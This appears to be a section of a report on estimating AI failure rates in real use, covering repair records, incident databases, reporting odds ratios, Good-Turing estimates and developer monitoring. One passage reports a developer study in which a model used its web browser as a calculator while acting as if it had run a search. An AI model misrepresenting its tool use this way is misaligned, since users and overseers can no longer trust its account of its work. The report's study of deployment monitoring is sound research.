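Theodoro (2026), in *Estimating the agent actions that no log recorded*, tested the approach where the true number of actions was known. Theodoro replayed AI agents' actions on a test system while the programs that forwarded its logs kept crashing and restarting, then estimated the number of actions from those logs and a record of the system's final state. The estimate's 95 percent interval contained the true number in 269 of 277 runs, or 97 percent. Theodoro had excluded another 23 runs because of problems with their records, and counting all of them as misses lowers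 the success rate to just under 90 percent.

With the two activity logs alone, the interval contained the true number in only 10 of the 277 runs. In a related simulation, Theodoro made the other logs lose 20 percent more of the actions that left no trace in the final state. The interval then contained the true number only 19 percent of the time, instead of 95 percent, but it was hardly any wider, so an analyst who saw only the result would have had no sign of the problem.

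The best-known lists of AI failures suit this method poorly. When Mengesha and colleagues wrote, the AI Incident Database had 1,460 incidents and the OECD's monitor had 9,218, but both depend heavily on news reports, and probably on many of the same ones, which makes the overlap too large and the estimate too low. The OECD's software can also split one incident into several entries when articles appear more than four days apart. This makes the estimate too high, and we have no reason to expect the two errors to cancel.

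### Comparing the mix of faults between tools

Drug regulators receive voluntary reports of side effects without reliable figures on how many people took each drug. They use the reporting odds ratio to check whether a side effect makes up an unusually large part of the reports about one drug. The same calculation works for repairs if repairers record which AI tool made the faulty work:

| Repaired documents | Invented citations | Other faults |
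|---|---|---|
| From tool X | *a* = 30 | *b* = 70 |
| From all other tools | *c* = 60 | *d* = 340 |

$$\text{ROR} = \frac{a/c}{b/d} = \frac{30/60}{70/340} \approx 2.4$$

The odds that a repair concerns an invented citation are 2.4 times as high for tool X as for the others, with a 95 percent interval from about 1.5 to 4.0. *Conducting and interpreting disproportionality analyses derived from spontaneous reporting systems* (Cutroneo, Sartori and colleagues, 2024) includes a common rule that a result deserves a closer look if the lower limit is above 1 and there are at least three reports. This result meets both conditions. The method doesn't require knowing how many people used each tool, because if twice as many people used tool X and it failed as often as before, its counts *a* and *b* would both double and the ratio would stay the same.

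For the same reason, the ratio can't show which tool is safer. Suppose tool X and the other tools had each produced 100,000 documents. Tool X would have caused 30 repairs for invented citations and the others 60, so its documents would be half as likely to need that repair. Its ratio is high only because its other faults are even rarer relative to those of the other tools. Cutroneo and colleagues advise against using such ratios to compare the safety of drugs, and report that they correlate only weakly to moderately with actual risk.

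The ratio also depends on people's reporting habits. Doctors report a side effect more often after a warning or news story about it. *Exploring the complexities of disproportionality analysis in pharmacovigilance* lists lawsuits and duplicate reports from patients, doctors and manufacturers as other causes of increased reporting. Similarly, ChatGPT's association with fake legal citations could lead repairers to check its documents more carefully than those from a less famous tool.

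Another bias arises if users give the newest model their hardest work, as doctors often give new drugs to sicker patients. A very common complaint can also hide a rare one. If thousands of clients ask for text to sound less generic, an unusual fault in one tool makes up a smaller share of that tool's reports and may not stand out.

Cutroneo and colleagues consider the method best for rare events with few causes other than a drug. Invented citations fit that description fairly well, since people rarely made them up before chatbots, but dull prose doesn't, because people write plenty of it themselves. The main obstacle to applying the method to legal citations is that most of the US court cases involving lawyers don't name the tool used.

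### Incident databases, complaints and developers' monitoring

Repair records are one of several sources on AI failures in real use, and each has different gaps.

| Source | Total volume available? | What it covers best | What it tends to miss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Repair records | Rarely | Ordinary faults in finished work | Faults nobody notices or pays to fix |
| AI incident databases | No | Dramatic, public harm | Routine faults, slow harm, events outside English-language news |
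| Users' complaints | Sometimes, to the developer | Faults that users recognise | Faults that users tolerate or don't know where to report |
| Developers' monitoring | Yes, to the developer | Faults visible in a conversation | What happens to the work afterwards |

Before an incident can enter a public database, someone has to notice the harm, attribute it to AI, write it down and make it public. *From Incidents to Insights* (2025) warns that such data generally reflect how people report incidents more than how often they happen. A few volunteers can have a large influence. Mengesha and colleagues counted 5,866 submissions to the AI Incident Database, 84 percent of them from 123 named people. *Whose Risks Count?* (2026) says that relying on the media gives large, English-speaking AI companies too much weight.

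Repair records cover some faults that would probably never reach these databases, such as a blurred logo. But they omit other failures that the databases include, such as wrongful arrests, because a freelancer can't repair them.

Complaining takes less effort than hiring a repairer, but people have to know where to complain. In *FLARE-AI* (2026), Longpre, Zhu and colleagues compared 12 systems for reporting flaws in AI. Many of the researchers they spoke to had never heard of the existing options, and only three of the 12 accepted anonymous reports. A complaint also rarely comes with a corrected version, so the developer may learn that a client disliked a contract without learning which clause was wrong.

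Developers have by far the best data on how much people use their products. In *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, Williams, Sheahan and colleagues at OpenAI (2026) analysed about 1.3 million ChatGPT conversations from four releases. They used an AI grader to look for 20 kinds of misbehaviour, such as deceiving the user about the use of tools, so they could calculate rates. In 35.2 of every 100,000 cases, for example, GPT-5.4 used its web browser as a calculator while acting as if it had run a search.

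But the data exclude business accounts, coding sessions and conversations with attached files, where much of the work that needs repair originates. The grader also can't check what happens to the work after the conversation, such as whether a logo prints correctly. *Incident Analysis for AI Agents* (2025) points out that outsiders usually can't examine such data.

### What a repairer should write down

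A useful repair record would connect what the AI produced with what went wrong later. The earlier bakery logo example, with invented hours, dates and volumes, shows what such a record might contain.

| Field | Entry for the bakery logo |
|---|---|
| Original and corrected versions | The PNG file and the vector file that replaced it |
| Intended use | Printing ten inches wide on cotton bags |
| Fault type | Unfit for production: resolution too low |
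| Severity | High: the bags would have been unsaleable |
| Hours | 1.5, including 0.5 to find the problem |
| Tool and version | Name and release of the image generator, used through its website |
| Who found it, and when | Print shop, before printing, 3 March |
| Date of creation | 20 February |
| Total volume | 40 AI-generated files received in March, 12 of them needing repair |

The intended use is essential because the same file was fine on the bakery's website. The two dates show the reporting lag. Anyone who doubts the fault type or severity can compare the original with the corrected version. Separating the time spent finding the fault from the time spent fixing it would also capture some of the effort that an edit count such as HTER leaves out.

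Developers told Longpre and colleagues that they need to know a model's name and version, how the user accessed it, and where the user is. Of these details, most of the 12 reporting systems have a standard field only for the name, and a name such as "ChatGPT" covers many models.

Freelancers can't fill in the last row of the table, but a print shop could, because it receives good files as well as bad ones. Journals, app stores and courts also receive both. Each would have to record everything it checked. The bakery's print shop could then report that 12 of 40 AI-generated files, or 30 percent, needed repair. With so few files, the 95 percent interval runs from about 18 to 45 percent, but pooling data from several shops would narrow it. The shop would also have to ask customers whether they used AI, and not all would tell the truth.

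### Confidentiality, cost and incentives

Most clients would refuse to publish both the original and repaired versions of their work, because a contract may contain trade secrets and a program may contain passwords. Repairers could keep the files private, share only the fault type, severity, hours and tool, and let an auditor inspect a few of the files with the client's permission. Court filings are an easier place to start because many are already public.

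Filling in the form also takes time. At the 65 dollars an hour one illustrator charges, ten minutes comes to about 11 dollars, nearly 3 percent of the average Freelancer.com project. That seems affordable, but few freelancers would do it unpaid. The forms Longpre and colleagues reviewed have between 7 and 53 fields, and they note that longer forms help the recipient but discourage people from reporting. Their own form requires only six fields and adds others depending on the answers. A repair scheme could ask for a few basics on every job and pay for a full record of one job in ten, chosen at random.

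People who made or approved faulty work have reason to hide it. A lawyer may fear a sanction, and a consulting firm may fear losing a client. Trout and colleagues suggest a voluntary, anonymous reporting system modelled on aviation's, which would reduce that fear. They also want AI insurers to pool their incident data. Insurers know how many policies they have issued, so they can calculate the number of claims per policy, but few people would file a claim for a minor fault such as a blurred logo.

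Others gain from exaggerating AI's faults. A repairer paid by the hour may describe a small fault as serious, and an employee may blame AI for a personal mistake. A second person could grade the severity by comparing the original with the repaired version, without knowing who did the repair or which tool made the original. Keeping payment separate from the severity grade would also help, given what translation agencies learned about paying by the edit.

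If governments or customers began to judge developers by repair records, developers would have an incentive to lower the number of recorded repairs without reducing faults. For example, they could add a free "fix this" button to the product, which would move repairs from public platforms into private data. Users would probably welcome the button, but outsiders would no longer see the faults.

### Finding new kinds of failure

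Repair records are most useful for discovering faults that nobody thought to test for. A single blurred logo can be enough to prompt a new test, even if the record is incomplete and nobody knows the total number of logos.

Several recent proposals call for this kind of feedback. *Challenges to the Monitoring of Deployed AI Systems* (Rao, Keller and colleagues, 2026), a report from the US standards agency NIST, recommends using findings from deployed systems to improve pre-release tests. Its review of 87 papers and three workshops found no settled methods for monitoring and too little sharing of incident data. Longpre and colleagues offer a practical remedy, a form that produces a standard report and can send it to several developers and databases at once.

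Legal reporting duties won't capture deployment failures in ordinary work. According to Mengesha and colleagues, the EU's rules cover serious incidents involving certain high-risk or very capable systems. The laws in California and, from 2027, New York cover only extreme events at a few developers.

The Good–Turing method can help testers decide when they have checked enough deliverables. It estimates the chance that the next deliverable will show a new kind of failure by dividing the number of kinds seen exactly once by the number of deliverables checked. If testers check 1,000 deliverables and see 12 kinds of failure exactly once each, the chance is about 1.2 percent.

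A tester who keeps recalculating the simple estimate and stops at the first low value will tend to stop too early. *Controlling the Probability of Unknown Unknowns in Pre-Deployment Testing of AI Systems* (Li, Hays and colleagues, 2026) develops an upper limit that remains valid however often the tester checks it, and tries it on records of real coding sessions. The guarantee holds only if the sample represents real use or the tester corrects for the difference. Repair jobs don't represent real use, so a repairer could use the simple estimate only for the chance that the next repair job involves a new kind of fault. Even then, the repairer would never see a kind of fault that no client notices.

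### Tracking trends

Trends are easier to measure than absolute rates because a constant bias cancels out. If a print shop always misses a third of faulty files, and the share of files it flags as faulty falls from 30 to 20 percent, the true share has also fallen by a third. Mengesha and colleagues rely on the same principle. For repairs, however, the biases often change along with the AI, so a raw count of listings is an unreliable measure of the trend.

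A fixed group of print shops or editors would measure deployment failure much better than repair demand does if they used the same checklist each year and reported faults per file received. To have an 80 percent chance of detecting a fall in the fault rate from 30 to 20 percent, they would have to check about 290 files in each period. They would also need to recheck some files that had passed, in case faults were becoming harder to see, and to compare similar jobs, in case customers had become more ambitious.

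Developers could test new models on the requests that led to past repairs, but the results would poorly predict how often the models fail in general. Williams and colleagues' study shows why. Before a release, they took real conversations up to a user's message, had the new model write the next reply, and graded the replies. After the release, they used the same grader on the model's replies in actual use.

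When the rate of a banned kind of content changed by at least half, this method predicted the direction correctly 92 percent of the time. OpenAI's older test, made up of requests that had previously led to bad behaviour, was right only 54 percent of the time. A benchmark made entirely from repaired work would resemble the older test. It could show whether a developer had fixed known faults, but a forecast would also need ordinary requests.

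For GPT-5.4, even the better method's rate forecasts were no more accurate overall than assuming nothing would change, and it predicted the calculator trick at only a twentieth of its actual frequency. Williams and colleagues attribute most of their largest errors to differences between the simulation and the real product. When they used an old public collection of chats instead of recent private conversations, predictions were typically off by a factor of 2.4 rather than 1.75. Outside researchers could therefore make similar forecasts without a developer's cooperation, though less accurately.

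### Estimating rates

Turning the number of listings into a failure rate means solving the first equation for *f*:

$$f = \frac{L}{N \times d \times r \times p}$$

Even if researchers could estimate each of the four quantities in the denominator to within a factor of two, which would be hard, the result could be 16 times too high or too low if all the errors pointed the same way. If the errors were independent, the result would typically be within a factor of four, so an estimate of 5 percent could mean about 1 to 20 percent. Mengesha and colleagues recommend giving no estimate when the plausible range spans more than a factor of 100, and the worst case here spans a factor of 256.

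Platforms could not solve this by keeping better records, because they have no information on work that clients never post. *When Compliance Data Masquerades as Evaluation* (2026) argues that data can be accurate for their original purpose and still not support a comparison between AI systems. Freelancer.com's count may be a good measure of a growing line of business.

Local rates are more realistic. The print shop in the example found 12 faulty files among 40. If it sent the other 28 to an independent checker who found two more, the estimated failure rate would be 14 in 40, or 35 percent, and the shop would have caught 12 of the 14, or 86 percent. Those figures would apply only to that shop's customers and the tools they used in March, but another baker deciding whether to send the same shop an AI-generated logo would find them more useful than a worldwide count of repair listings.
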